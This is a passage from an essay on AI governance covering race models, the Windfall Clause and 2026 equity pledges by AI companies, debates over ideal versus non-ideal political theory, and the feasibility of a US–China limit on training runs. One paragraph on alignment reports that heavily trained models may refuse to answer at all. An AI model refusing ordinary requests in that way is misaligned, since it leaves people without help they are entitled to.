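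Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 in capability, enmity is 0.8, and both firms know this. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, because if it were any safer, the runner-up would gain by overtaking it. To overtake a leader at 0.25, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.05, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.05. Losing gives it an expected payoff of 0.05, since a safe win by the leader is worth 0.2 to it and has a 25% chance of happening. At that safety level, the race has a 75% chance of ending in disaster. Both firms would have done better if the leader had won with full safety, which would have given the leader 1 and the runner-up 0.2.

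Bova and colleagues compare this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, and the comparison fits closely matched firms. When firms are equally capable, even slight enmity reduces safety to zero. But a leader whose advantage is at least as large as the enmity can choose full safety. People can also change the level of enmity. A vision could make a race safer by making each side less afraid of the other's victory, though each would have to believe that the other would keep to the vision if it won.

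### The argument from large gains

Dafoe's warning against squabbling over relative gains resembles the "Paretotopian" argument for cooperation made by Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked at the same Oxford institute. Drexler's argument depends on how much advanced AI would increase total wealth.

Suppose two states each have a wealth of 1, and every tenfold rise in a state's wealth adds one point to its welfare. If AI only doubled their combined wealth, an equal split would add 0.30 points for each, while a winner that took 90% would gain 0.56. If AI multiplied their combined wealth by a hundred, an equal split would add 2.00 points for each, and a winner that took 90% would gain 2.26. Taking 90% instead of half would therefore nearly double a state's welfare gain in the first case but increase it by only 13% in the second.

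This affects how much risk a state should accept in racing instead of cooperating. Suppose cooperation has a 95% chance of success, and failure leaves everyone no better off than today. A state that was sure to win the race should accept up to a 49% chance that the race ends in failure if AI would double total wealth, but only 16% if AI would multiply it by a hundred. If failure could kill everyone, the state should accept even less risk.

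The usual reply is that states care about relative power. In the hundredfold case, the loser would be twenty times richer than it is today, but its rival would be nine times as rich as the loser and could afford a proportionally larger army. A government that cares only about its share of the total values the difference between 50% and 90% equally at any level of wealth, so growth gives it no reason to share.

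This reply is strong when the parties are rival states, but weaker for citizens and investors, who mostly want the money. Most governments probably care about both wealth and power. Large gains make racing less tempting to them, but income is a poor substitute for security. Dafoe wanted an international AI coalition to show outsiders credibly that it posed no threat to them. The Paretotopian argument similarly depends on each state being confident that a richer rival could not use its lead to coerce it.

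### Committing before anyone has won

Rivals may find it easier to agree on how to divide the gains while they don't know who will win. In the hundredfold case, a state with an even chance of getting 90% or 10% averages 1.78 points. An equal split gives it 2.00, so both states should prefer to share. Once a state has won, it would lose 0.26 points by sharing equally. Dafoe added that people give less weight to distant losses, and that an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich.

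*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) turns this argument into a contract between an AI company and an outside body that would distribute the money. The company's donations would depend on its annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The paper gives the following illustrative scale.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate the company gives on this part of its profit |
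| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. The company gives nothing from the first $268 billion of its profit, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). Its total contribution is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit. Apple would have given nothing in 2018, because its profit was about 0.06% of gross world product. Saudi Aramco was the only existing company in the 1% bracket, and they found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket.

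The rates apply only to the profit within each bracket, so a company always keeps more by earning more. With the 1% bracket, companies can practise donating while the sums are small, and it is harder for them to claim later that they never meant to be bound. Some critics worry about the effect on investment, because a project that returned 20% before tax would return only about 5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% donation. The 50% rate applies only to profits above a tenth of world output, so the problem is remote for any company.

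Signing the clause could help a company win over employees, customers and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study finding that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. They also argue that the low expected cost makes the clause legal under American corporate law, which requires directors to act in the company's interests.

O'Keefe and colleagues meant the clause mainly to spread wealth fairly, but it might also make a race safer. Bova and colleagues added it to their model. If the winner of the same race as before must give away half its prize, and firms value donated money at 80% of money they keep, enmity in effect falls from 0.8 to about 0.44, because the loser values what the winner donates. The leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41, because success becomes nearly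 twice as likely and the winner gives up only a tenth of its value. The loser's expected payoff rises from 0.05 to about 0.23.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should bind only if every competitor signs, so that no firm risks being the only one to give money away. In their model, joining benefits firms more often when the race is more dangerous, and firms rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. The second result is encouraging, but it covers only withdrawal before the race ends. The model assumes that the winner pays, but a company with superintelligence might be able to defy a court order to pay.

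No leading AI company appears to have signed the clause in this form, but several have tried or proposed something similar. In 2023, Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income* described OpenAI's cap on its first investors' returns. They could earn up to a hundred times what they had put in, and anything more would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. Such a promise gives rivals little assurance if the company that made it can change it. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, long before any investor could have reached it.

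By 2026 the discussion had moved from profits to company shares. OpenAI reportedly suggested to the Trump administration that leading American AI companies each put 5% of their equity into a public fund (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). It was unclear whether the other companies supported the idea. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a law that would make companies transfer 50% of their equity, along with voting rights and board seats. The bill's text, from his office, cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's own proposals for public wealth funds as support.

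Anthropic went furthest by itself. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), in October 2026 it committed 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion and Anthropic's value reached $1.5 trillion, the fund's stake could grow from $50 billion to $105 billion. Portfolio.hu's *Eljött a pillanat, amikor az AI-laboroknak fizetniük kell a gazdasági sokkokért?* (2026) called the plan a modified version of the Windfall Clause, since it depends on the value of shares instead of profits and leaves later additions to the board.

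Anthropic's plan costs shareholders something now, so it is more than a promise about the remote future. In other ways it is a weaker commitment than the clause. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so no independent distributor can enforce the commitment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* noted that the company had yet to announce the baseline or the rules for governing the fund. Anthropic closed its initial public offering in November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), so many new investors will now be watching the board's decisions.

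Pledges of this size would also do little to slow a race. If every competitor in the example above pledged 5% of the prize, the leader's safety would rise only from 0.25 to 0.26. Sanders's 50% matches the pledge that raised the leader's safety to 0.45 in that example, but an American law would not bind a foreign rival. The plans of 2026 are better seen as a way to share wealth than to make rivals more careful.

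### Visions and warnings

A shared vision can help rivals cooperate only if people care about it, and some people who work on AI risk think warnings of extinction are more motivating. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but a shared vision requires people to agree on what kind of future they want. A vision can also make the present look hopeless by comparison. And any honest description of life with superintelligence is likely to sound strange, as modern democracy would have sounded to someone under a medieval king.

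Defenders of ideal governance reply that some people who ignore talk of catastrophe may work hard for a future they want. They cite examples such as the Silicon Valley founders who were inspired by science fiction, and Al Gore's speech about a worldwide information network that would strengthen democracy and improve health care. These examples show that visions can motivate some people, but not that they work better than warnings, since nobody tried a warning on the same audience. Karnofsky once polled people on which of several utopias they would most like to live in, and one built around personal freedom did much better than the less liberal ones. The result is useful to anyone writing a vision, but the poll measured what people like, which may differ from what they will act on.

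The wealth-sharing plans of 2026 are better evidence about what motivates executives and officials. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) observed that a company could win a lot of political goodwill with a small gift of equity when public anxiety about jobs is growing. Anthropic cited the threat to workers as one reason for its fund. In this case, worry seems to have created the pressure to act, and the idea of shared ownership gave companies and politicians something to offer in response.

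The two games also suggest that warnings and designs do different jobs. A warning about the technology makes reckless victory look less valuable, and so may turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The rivals still need a design that specifies what counts as holding back, preferably one prepared before the crisis. A warning about the rival has the opposite effect, because it increases enmity and reduces each side's confidence in the other. A government gives its public reasons both to stop and to hurry when it says that superintelligence could kill everyone and that the enemy must never build it first.

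## Whether choosing the next step requires knowing the ideal

The two rival states will have to make decisions long before anyone finishes designing their ideal institutions. Suppose they can agree this year either to notify each other before very large training runs or to set up a hotline for accidents. Some philosophers think the two governments only need to work out which agreement would leave the world better off. Others think they also need to know which institutions they ultimately want, because an improvement today can prevent a larger one later.

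### Comparing two available options

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in a 2006 article that a description of a perfectly just society is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding how to make an actual society more just. He developed the argument in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Jubb (2016), in *Norms, evaluations and ideal and non-ideal theory*, describes the 2006 article as the most widely shared starting point of the current debate over ideal theory.

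In Sen's best-known illustration, nobody needs to know that Everest is the highest mountain in the world to find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley. In *The Idea of Justice*, a lecture he gave while writing the book of the same name, Sen (2008) likewise argued that a person can judge a Picasso against a Dali without identifying the perfect picture. He also compared the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people lacked medical insurance, with a United States that had solved this problem and no others. Neither country would be perfectly just, so a theory that only separates just societies from unjust ones would put both in the same category, even though the second is clearly better.

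Knowing the ideal is also not enough to choose the next step, because an option can resemble the ideal more than another does and still be worse. Someone who likes red wine best may prefer white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red. Similarly, suppose the ideal for two states is a joint agency with inspectors. An agency without inspectors would resemble that ideal more than a hotline would, but it could do more harm if it made each state wrongly believe that the other was complying.

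People can compare two options without measuring how far each is from an ideal. A defender of ideals might reply that the ideal is still a useful yardstick if people measure distance from it in the right way. Suppose the ideal treaty carries no risk of catastrophe, and the two treaties on offer carry risks of 3% and 8%. The first is closer to the ideal, but anyone who can estimate the two risks already knows that 3% is better than 8% without referring to the ideal. The ideal would add something only if both more and less than some middle amount were worse, as may be true of inspections, since too few miss cheating and too many expose military secrets. Even then, a designer can compare two schemes directly by how much cheating they catch and how many secrets they expose.

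Sen's argument proves that people who have a standard for comparing two situations can rank them without knowing the best one, but it leaves open whether ideals help people find that standard. Designers who imagine a good international agency may discover how much they value secrecy, though they might learn as much by imagining a terrible agency or studying a real one. *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) rejects Sen's claim that ideals are redundant, but agrees with him that theorists should spend more of their effort on changes that would make the world more just.

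The argument also covers only comparisons of situations as they stand. A government that ranks a hotline above a notification agreement on that basis has not yet considered what each would lead to.

### Why an improvement can be a mistake

In reply, the philosopher A. John Simmons accepted in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) that people can compare two lower mountains without knowing about the highest. But he argued that if they want to reach the highest eventually, they also need to know whether either of the lower ones is on the way.

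*The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison 2025) describes two ways local improvements can lead reformers astray. First, two changes may each do good alone but harm together. For example, strict secrecy about AI models would make theft harder and mutual inspection would make cheating harder, but if a state adopted both, its secrecy rules might keep inspectors from seeing anything useful. The economists' theory of the second best concerns a related problem. Second, adopting one change may make it harder to adopt another that would do good in combination with it. Karnofsky's founders face this second problem when they start with a conventional charter and hope to fix it later.

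Simmons took from Rawls three tests for a policy meant to move an unjust society towards justice. The policy must be politically possible, so people must be able to adopt it under current conditions. It must be morally permissible, so reformers can't wrong people just because their goal is good. And it must be likely to be effective, by which Simmons meant that it puts society in a better position to reach full justice, beyond removing one injustice now. A policy could pass this last test even if it made things temporarily worse, and a popular improvement could fail it. Simmons also gave priority to the most grievous injustices.

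Suppose the two states could quickly reduce the danger by seizing all the advanced chips in a small third country. This might be possible and even effective, but it is probably not permissible. A hotline would easily pass the tests of possibility and permissibility, but whether it is effective in Simmons's sense depends on what happens next. Officials who use it every week may come to trust each other enough to discuss inspections, or both governments may decide the hotline has dealt with the problem.

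Simmons defines effectiveness in terms of a target, so testing for it requires one. Judging permissibility less obviously requires an ideal, since most people can see that the seizure is wrong without a theory of the perfect international order. Jubb partly defends Simmons on this point. He argues that Sen treats political theory as a way of ranking states of affairs, while Rawls's ideal describes the rules people must follow to respect one another as free and equal. Someone who cares mainly about such rules can use the ideal even if it never helps to rank two policies. But Jubb warns that no formula turns the ideal's rules into rules for a worse world. For instance, it is complicated to say when people may deceive or use force against those who have stopped respecting their rights. A state that suspects its treaty partner of cheating would get little help from knowing that neither side would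 lie in an ideal world.

Simmons is right that reformers need foresight, but they may need less than he asks for. Suppose notification could lead to any of three good long-term arrangements and the hotline to none. The two governments would then have a strong reason to choose notification, even if they didn't know which of the three was best.

### Gaus's landscape

The philosopher Gerald Gaus developed the mountain comparison into a model in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). Each possible set of institutions is a point on a landscape. Similar institutions lie close together, and a point's height represents how just its institutions would be. The ideal is the highest peak.

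The shape of the landscape determines whether people need to know where that peak is. If the land rises smoothly to a single summit, people can reach it by always walking uphill, so Sen's comparisons are enough. If the heights are completely random, people can't infer anything about the surrounding points from the highest one, so it is hard to use as a guide. Gaus therefore thought an ideal could usefully guide reform only on landscapes between these extremes, which have several peaks but enough order that people can infer something about a point from its neighbours.

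The table gives an example with five arrangements for the two states, from the most secretive to the most shared. The scores are invented, and the states can move only one row at a time.

| Arrangement | What the states do | Invented score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret national projects | Each government takes over its country's most advanced AI work and guards it closely | 50 |
| No agreement | Companies and governments race as they do now | 30 |
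| Open register | Each state reveals where its largest data centres are, but nobody inspects them yet | 25 |
| Joint inspectorate | Inspectors from both states check the limit on training runs | 60 |
| Joint agency | Both states do their most dangerous work together under shared control | 90 |

The states start with no agreement, which scores 30. Their best next step is secret national projects, which score 50 because they would make theft harder and give each government clear control of its own side. The open register scores 25, slightly worse than no agreement, because it shows each side where to aim an attack before anyone can catch cheating. But the register leads to the joint agency, while secret projects lead away from it. A state that compared only its immediate options would choose secret projects and stay there, since every move from there lowers the score. If the register scored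 55 instead, the same state would reach the agency by always taking the best available step, without identifying the agency as the ideal.

So far the example favours Simmons. Gaus's main objection is that people can predict fairly well how an arrangement close to their own would work, because they have experience of most of its parts, but they know much less about one that differs in many ways at once. Reformers must therefore choose between a nearby improvement they can be fairly sure of and a distant ideal that may be worse than it looks or impossible to reach.

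Suppose that the states can certainly set up the register, but each of the two later steps has only a probability q of success, and a failed step leaves them permanently where they are. The average final score of the route towards the agency is

25(1 − q) + 60q(1 − q) + 90q² = 25 + 35q + 30q².

The route is worth more than 50 only if q is above 0.5. If each later step has an 80% chance of success, the route is worth about 72 and the states should take it. At 30%, it is worth about 38 and they should choose secret projects.

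Doubts about the agency itself can also change the choice. With q at 0.6, the route is worth about 57. If there is a one in three chance that a faction would capture the agency and reduce its score to 0, the agency's average score falls from 90 to 60, and the value of the route falls to 46. Secret projects then become the better choice, even though the route is no harder than before.

The example also shows how much knowing the ideal helps. If the states had never thought of a joint agency and saw the inspectorate as the last step, they would choose the register only if the next step had at least a 71% chance of success. Knowing about the agency lowers the chance they need to 50%. But they can use this knowledge only if they also estimate the scores of the nearer arrangements and the chance of moving between them.

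Gaus thought that a theorist devoted to the ideal would often ask people to give up fairly certain improvements for an ideal nobody could see clearly. He called this the tyranny of the ideal. Carroll, in *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View*, agrees that defenders of a target underestimate how hard it is to identify the target and find a way there. Gaus's remedy was an open society in which people with different ideas of justice try different social arrangements and learn from one another. This is attractive for privacy laws or safety standards, because one country can copy what worked in another. But it is a poor way to find out how much secrecy a superintelligence project can safely have, since one country's failed experiment could harm everyone.

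### Whether AI decisions are hard to reverse

If the two states could leave secret national projects whenever they liked, they would lose little by trying them. Suppose each later step towards the agency has either an 80% or a 20% chance of success, and the states consider both equally likely. The route would be worth about 72 in the first case and 33 in the second, or 53 on average. The states could set up secret projects and wait until research on inspection settled the question. They would then set out for the agency if the chance was 80%, and otherwise keep the secret projects, which score 50. Their average final score would be about 61, and they would have 50 in the meantime.

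If secret projects are permanent, however, choosing them gives the states 50 for good, while setting out for the agency at once is worth 53. Waiting with no agreement until they knew more would be better still. They would have only 30 in the meantime, but their average final score would again be about 61. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to refuse the tempting nearby step, as Simmons would advise. It is a weaker reason to set out for the ideal at once, because the register can't be undone either once each state knows where the other's data centres are. Setting out at once makes sense mainly if waiting is very dangerous, which it may be in a race to build AI.

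Some decisions about AI are permanent. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall the copies people have made. Other decisions become harder to reverse with time. Secret national projects would employ officials, contractors and generals whose careers depended on them, and an authority with a monopoly on the most advanced AI could probably resist anyone who wanted to dissolve it. But a legislature can amend a reporting rule within a year or two, and Sen's method suits that kind of decision.

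Safeguards may often be easier to remove than concentrations of power. OpenAI, for example, dropped its cap on investors' returns, but a government that has taken control of a country's best computers has little reason to give them back. A designer should therefore be more suspicious of an improvement within reach that concentrates power than of one that adds a check.

Some critics of ideal theory think reformers can take the long run seriously without a target. They recommend steps that make a society better at improving itself, such as teaching people how institutions work or leaving later reformers free to change course. If the two states agreed to limit training runs for three years, they would gain experience of inspections and have to review what they had learned when the limit expired. The expiry date would let them replace a bad limit, but it would also allow a reckless government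 to wait for a good one to lapse, and each state might trust the other less as the date approached.

### Whether the end is too uncertain to aim at

Gaus's objection is particularly strong for AI, because the technology changes what the best institutions would be. A joint agency that controls large data centres may look ideal while advanced models need them. If developers later find a way to train equally capable models on a few hundred ordinary chips, the agency will control the wrong thing. Karl Popper made the general point decades earlier that if people expect to revise their final aim on the way, the steps they have already taken may lead away from the new one. Gaus later cited Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting. The best forecasters sometimes predict well five or even ten years ahead, but do little better than chance much further out.

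One answer from defenders of AI ideal governance is that broad strategies need not depend on controversial technical claims, and that a good strategy should have several routes to its goal. Two states, for example, could aim for a world in which neither can secretly build a system that threatens the other. They might do this through chip inspections, a joint agency or a yet-to-be-invented method of checking software, so an unexpected technical development would be less likely to make the goal useless.

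This helps, but a goal that fits every route is less useful for choosing among them. Aiming for a world without secret dangerous systems counts against secret national projects, but it doesn't help states decide whether to begin with a register or a hotline. To make the goal more useful, they would have to specify the institutions, which would bring back the uncertainty. Ideal theorists sometimes reply that the target can be provisional and people can revise it as they learn. That is sensible, but a target that people expect to change is a weak reason to give up a fairly certain gain today.

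The defenders also answer that planning can be useful even if nobody follows the plan. A group might decide that in the best future machines would do all the work, and later find that this is impossible. It would still have learned that its members value leisure, and could look for other ways to spread leisure more equally. Choosing between visions can also affect policy now. If people want machines to take over only dull work, companies should build systems that cooperate with workers. If people want machines to do everything, a universal basic income is more urgent. This is a good argument for thinking about ideals, but it supports them as a way to clarify values, which Sen could accept.

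Sceptics also doubt that designing from ideals is the best use of researchers' time. *How do political scientists do good?*, an online post by someone in the first week of a political science doctorate at Georgetown University, is pessimistic about designing institutions from principles, saying that the area has been crowded since Hobbes's *Leviathan* and that few people want to hear about bold redesigns of democracy. In the comments, the author calls it "crowded and low-leverage" to start from a moral philosophy and design an institution backwards from it. The author thinks that studying how institutions work in practice, and then judging them against different ethical aims, is both more neglected and more effective.

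The author was choosing a career and gave a talent for empirical work as one of the reasons. The discussion was also about how governments might represent future generations, and the author had not yet looked closely at research on AI governance. Dafoe found in 2018 that ideal governance was the least developed part of that field, though political philosophy may well be crowded. The post itself mentions that quadratic voting, which was designed from principles, had some good results when Colorado's legislature tried it.

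The empirical method is nevertheless good at finding faults that a designer working from principles might miss. The author discussed a proposal for assemblies to represent future people, modeled partly on Ireland's citizens' assemblies. The author objected to giving members lifetime seats, since Ireland had chosen new members for each issue. An interest group would gain much more by capturing a member who served for life, and a faction that happened to get few seats would wait a long time for another chance. The same objection would apply to lifetime seats on the board of a joint AI agency.

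### What AI alignment suggests

Pattison argues that developers of language models have made progress on alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human values, without first having an account of perfect behaviour. One of the main alignment techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one without having to describe a perfect answer. Developers use many such judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

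Other parts of alignment practice also seem closer to Sen than to Rawls. Developers look for harmful behaviour, often by hiring people to provoke it, and correct the failures they find. In early 2025, when Pattison was writing, their rules mostly listed what a model should avoid. He compares the work to climbing out of a pit, which people can do by many routes without agreeing on which mountain to climb afterwards. He also argues that training pushes models away from harm more than towards an ideal, since models that receive too much training may refuse to answer at all, which is almost always harmless but is not how an ideal assistant would behave.

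Some companies have since given models written principles. Anthropic's "constitutional AI", for example, has a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a list of principles. Pattison does not count this as ideal theory, because Anthropic chose the first principles largely by trial and error and described none of them as a vision of perfect justice. But he accepts that developers could include such a vision in the list. He expects ideals to become more useful when AI systems have to plan for the long term, do good as well as avoid harm, or serve cultures with different values.

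Pattison's case is good evidence that people can improve something without first describing its perfect form, but weaker evidence that local improvement leads to a good end. He relies on the steady progress made since early language models, which set a low standard, particularly in resisting toxic speech. The two states in the invented example would also see steady progress as they moved from 30 to 50, and they couldn't tell from it that they were heading for a dead end. Progress in what chatbots say is also limited evidence about systems that act by themselves for long periods.

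The method applies best to institutions that resemble software. A developer can compare thousands of answers in a week, test a new model privately and return to the old one if the new one is worse. A regulator that sets reporting rules for AI companies can also compare two reporting forms and withdraw the worse one, though much more slowly. The two states will get very few attempts at a treaty, and each attempt will change how much they trust each other in the next. They also face opponents who respond to what they do, whereas a developer controls the model it is training.

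The image of the pit applies to AI governance better than the training method does. Governments that disagree about the best world order can agree that a war over data centres and an AI system that nobody can control are both unacceptable, and they can compare treaties by how likely each is to prevent these outcomes. They would still have to look several steps ahead, because secret national projects might reduce the risk of theft this year but make war more likely in ten years.

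## What makes an institution feasible

Comparing treaties is useful only if governments could adopt at least one of them. When critics call a plan for AI infeasible, they may mean that it is impossible, that it would probably fail, or that nobody in power wants it. An advocate needs a different answer to each objection.

### Hard and soft constraints

In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith say that something is feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about, and they distinguish two kinds of obstacle. A hard constraint, such as a law of nature or a contradiction, rules an option out. A soft constraint, such as public opinion or distrust between states, makes success less likely and can change. In *Justice and Feasibility* (2017), Gilabert illustrates the difference with a strike. Strikers can't win every worker in a country a wage above the country's average,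 because that is a contradiction. A fiercely individualistic culture only makes them less likely to build a strong union than they would be in a culture of solidarity.

Few serious proposals for governing AI break a hard constraint. A treaty would break one if it let inspectors see everything in a data centre while letting the owner keep everything secret. The need for approval by two-thirds of the United States Senate is only a soft constraint, even if there is currently no prospect of getting the votes.

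Something impossible today may become possible later. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, gives the example of someone who knows no Portuguese and can't speak it fluently this afternoon, but could after a few years of study. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, adds that people may misjudge what is possible because they lack knowledge. Space flight was always compatible with the laws of nature, but engineers in 1900 had no way to achieve it. Checking a rival's software without learning its secrets may likewise be possible but beyond current engineering. Hamlin points out that if ignorance is the only obstacle to something desirable, people have a reason to pay for research, although the money then can't go to other good causes.

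Gilabert and others also want a feasible institution to be stable, so that people can keep it once they set it up. Suppose the two rival states have a 40% chance of setting up a joint inspectorate, which would then have a 5% chance of collapsing each year. Once set up, it would have a 36% chance of lasting twenty years, so the states have only a 14% chance of getting an inspectorate that lasts that long.

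Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, denies that stability is part of feasibility. His example is a spinning top, which people can balance on its point even though a nudge will knock it over. He treats stability as something we may want from an institution once we have it. A treaty drafter doesn't need to settle this dispute, but she does need to estimate both how likely states are to sign and how likely they are to stay, since measures that make a treaty easier to sign, such as a right to withdraw at short notice, may also make it easier to abandon.

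### The chance of success if the parties try

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith compare options that break no hard constraint by how probable success would be if the agent tried. This can differ greatly from the probability that the option will come about. The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that neither project can come about unless somebody tries.

| Project | Chance that the parties try | Chance of success if they try | Chance that it happens |
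| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint inspectorate | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Software that checks a rival's training runs remotely | 80% | 20% | 16% |

The inspectorate is three times as feasible as the software, but the software is more likely to exist one day. An investor betting on the future should look at the last column, while a government deciding whether to try should look at the column before it, because its own willingness is what it is deciding. Lawford-Smith had a moral reason for leaving willingness out of feasibility. If refusal made an action infeasible, people could escape any duty by refusing to do it.

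Feasibility also depends on who is trying. As Silva explains the account, an agent's soft constraints include other people's motives but not the agent's own. If both states try to set up the inspectorate, they have a 60% chance of succeeding. Suppose that if only one government tries at first, there is a 30% chance that the other will join in. The inspectorate is then only 18% feasible for that government, although it is 60% feasible for the pair. Officials on each side could therefore truthfully say that their own efforts would probably fail, even though the main obstacle is the other side's reluctance.

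Gilabert later made the account stricter by requiring that the agent can actually try. In his example, a spider is about to attack Pedro's friend. Pedro could easily brush it away if he decided to, but his phobia may prevent him from deciding. Gilabert therefore distinguishes between an agent's ability to decide, to carry out the decision and to get the desired result. A president might be able to decide on a treaty and sign it, but not to hold a coalition together through ten years of inspections.

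Some philosophers call a project feasible only if its chance of success passes some threshold. Gilabert resists fixed thresholds because they hide differences between options on the same side of the line. A project can also be worth trying when its odds are low. If a psychopath will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, you should draw a card, even though the odds are 1 in 52. Suppose a treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 2% but has only a 5% chance of success. Trying for it reduces the risk by 0.4 percentage points, a large reduction when the catastrophe could kill everyone. Governments should try unless failed talks would do harm or use up effort that could achieve more elsewhere.

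### The feasibility frontier

Wiens thinks this approach understates how money, technology and institutions constrain us, because it lets them affect only the odds. We can obtain only so much of each, even if nobody knows exactly where the limits lie. He starts from the economists' production possibility frontier, which marks the largest combinations of goods that an economy can produce with its labour, capital and materials. His feasibility frontier does the same for social and political arrangements. Its resources also include institutional capacity and political will, meaning how much governments or companies will give up and risk for a safer outcome.

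An arrangement lies within the frontier only if people can meet all its requirements at the same time. Suppose the two states have 10 units of political will and 4 units of verification technology, and can convert 2 units of will, in the form of budgets and access for researchers, into 1 unit of technology. An inspectorate requires 6 units of each, which the states can reach exactly by converting 4 units of will. A joint agency requires 8 units of will and 6 of technology. The states could meet either requirement alone, but developing enough technology would leave them with only 6 units of will.

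The states could also invest some of their will to create more. A year of notifying each other about large training runs might use 1 unit of will and create 3, as officials found the other side's notices accurate. The states would then have 12 units, enough for both the research and the agency. Strictly speaking, Wiens would say the agency was feasible all along if they could make this investment. But it was feasible only by a later date, so anyone who calls an institution infeasible should say by when. The stock of will can also shrink, for instance if one government catches the other's inspectors spying.

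Wiens counts what agents can't bring themselves to do among the constraints on feasibility. His best argument for this is that when the stakes are high and nobody can be sure of the others, fear may leave even well-meaning parties without the motivation to cooperate first. He suggests that international economic cooperation broke down between the world wars for this reason. Two governments in an assurance game are in much the same position.

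Silva defends the idea of soft constraints against this criticism. Some financial and institutional limits are hard and others are soft, and he thinks those on American health care are soft. The United States has the resources for a fairer and cheaper system, but voters, politicians and interest groups stand in the way, and reformers might persuade them or strike a bargain. Silva also thinks we should assess one goal at a time before asking what else it would displace. Otherwise, we couldn't call baking a cake on Sunday feasible without checking that we could also make every other dish we like.

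Both approaches are useful to someone designing a treaty. She can use the conditional account to judge which of several treaties is more likely to succeed, and the frontier to take into account that they all draw on the same limited supply of trust and attention. Neither approach provides the numbers she would need for these judgments. Wiens himself doubts that anyone can estimate the frontier with confidence beyond the medium term, and he advises political philosophers to study actual social failures instead of setting distant targets.

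### Whether "they will never do it" is an objection

Estlund (2011) argues in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* that showing people will never do something does not refute the claim that they ought to do it. So if a philosopher claims that the two governments ought to stop training systems nobody can control, a diplomat does not refute the claim by answering that they never will.

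He grants that people are not obliged to do what they can't do. But people often fail to do things they could easily do, so predicting that they won't do something is no evidence that they can't. If nobody ever meets a standard, the fault may lie with people's behaviour rather than the standard.

According to Estlund, a person can do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. Someone too uncaring ever to try to help his neighbour may therefore still be able to help her. This is Estlund's reply to a critic who says that people can't bring themselves to act, perhaps because human nature is too selfish. Estlund adds that we can morally judge people for being unable to bring themselves to do something. For example, some men can't stand to be at a business meeting with a woman. Anyone arranging a meeting may have to plan around this, but those men still have a duty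 to take part without discriminating.

Gilabert objects that Estlund's selfish people seem merely unlikely to act. The clearest cases of people who can't will something involve phobias, which Estlund mostly sets aside. Gilabert also argues that nobody can do something intentionally without being able to will it, so if "ought" implies "can do", it also implies "can will". Wiens challenged the same step, and Estlund (2015) defended it in *Reply to Wiens*.

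This disagreement matters less for governments than for people with phobias. A government that turns down a treaty has usually weighed the disadvantages and decided against it, so it could sign but won't. A government that refuses out of fear has a better excuse. If holding back alone would leave a state at its rival's mercy, its duty is probably to hold back if the rival does, and meanwhile to help create the conditions in which both can.

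Estlund calls any institutional proposal that ignores how people will actually behave "worthless", so his argument does not excuse careless treaty drafting. In *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020) he again limits his defence to principles of justice, as opposed to practical proposals. He borrows the example of Professor Procrastinate from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor has a duty to accept a book review and write it. But he will never write it if he accepts, so many philosophers think he should decline.

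A state may be in the professor's position. It ought to sign a limit on training runs and keep to it. But if its legislature will never fund the inspections, signing could lead the other side to relax without good reason, and a smaller promise would be safer. A theorist can still say that the state ought to sign and comply, but whoever drafts the agreement has to account for what the current legislature will do.

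Political realists would go further. Cozzaglio and Favara (2021) use Wiens's frontier to examine what realists mean by feasibility. They cite Mark Philp, who describes realism as an approach that makes feasibility central to judging political action. On this view, a leader who uses up her support on a hopeless treaty has acted badly, however just the treaty is. That is a good reply to a politician who uses a noble aim as an excuse, but it doesn't refute Estlund's claim, since he never said that leaders should pursue every just arrangement regardless of the odds. Realists also need some standard besides feasibility to criticise governments that could easily do better.

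### Dafoe's six conditions, rescored

Dafoe's six conditions for cooperation over AI work as a checklist of soft constraints. The table compares his 2018 view of each condition with a rough score for a mutual limit on large training runs between the United States and China. He already saw possible creative technical ways then to make verification easier and reduce the harm that cheating could do.

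| Condition | Dafoe's view in 2018 | A US–China limit on training runs in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides see a strong interest in agreement | Could be favourable, if they come to see the danger | Mixed |
| They otherwise trust each other | Fairly favourable | Clearly worse |
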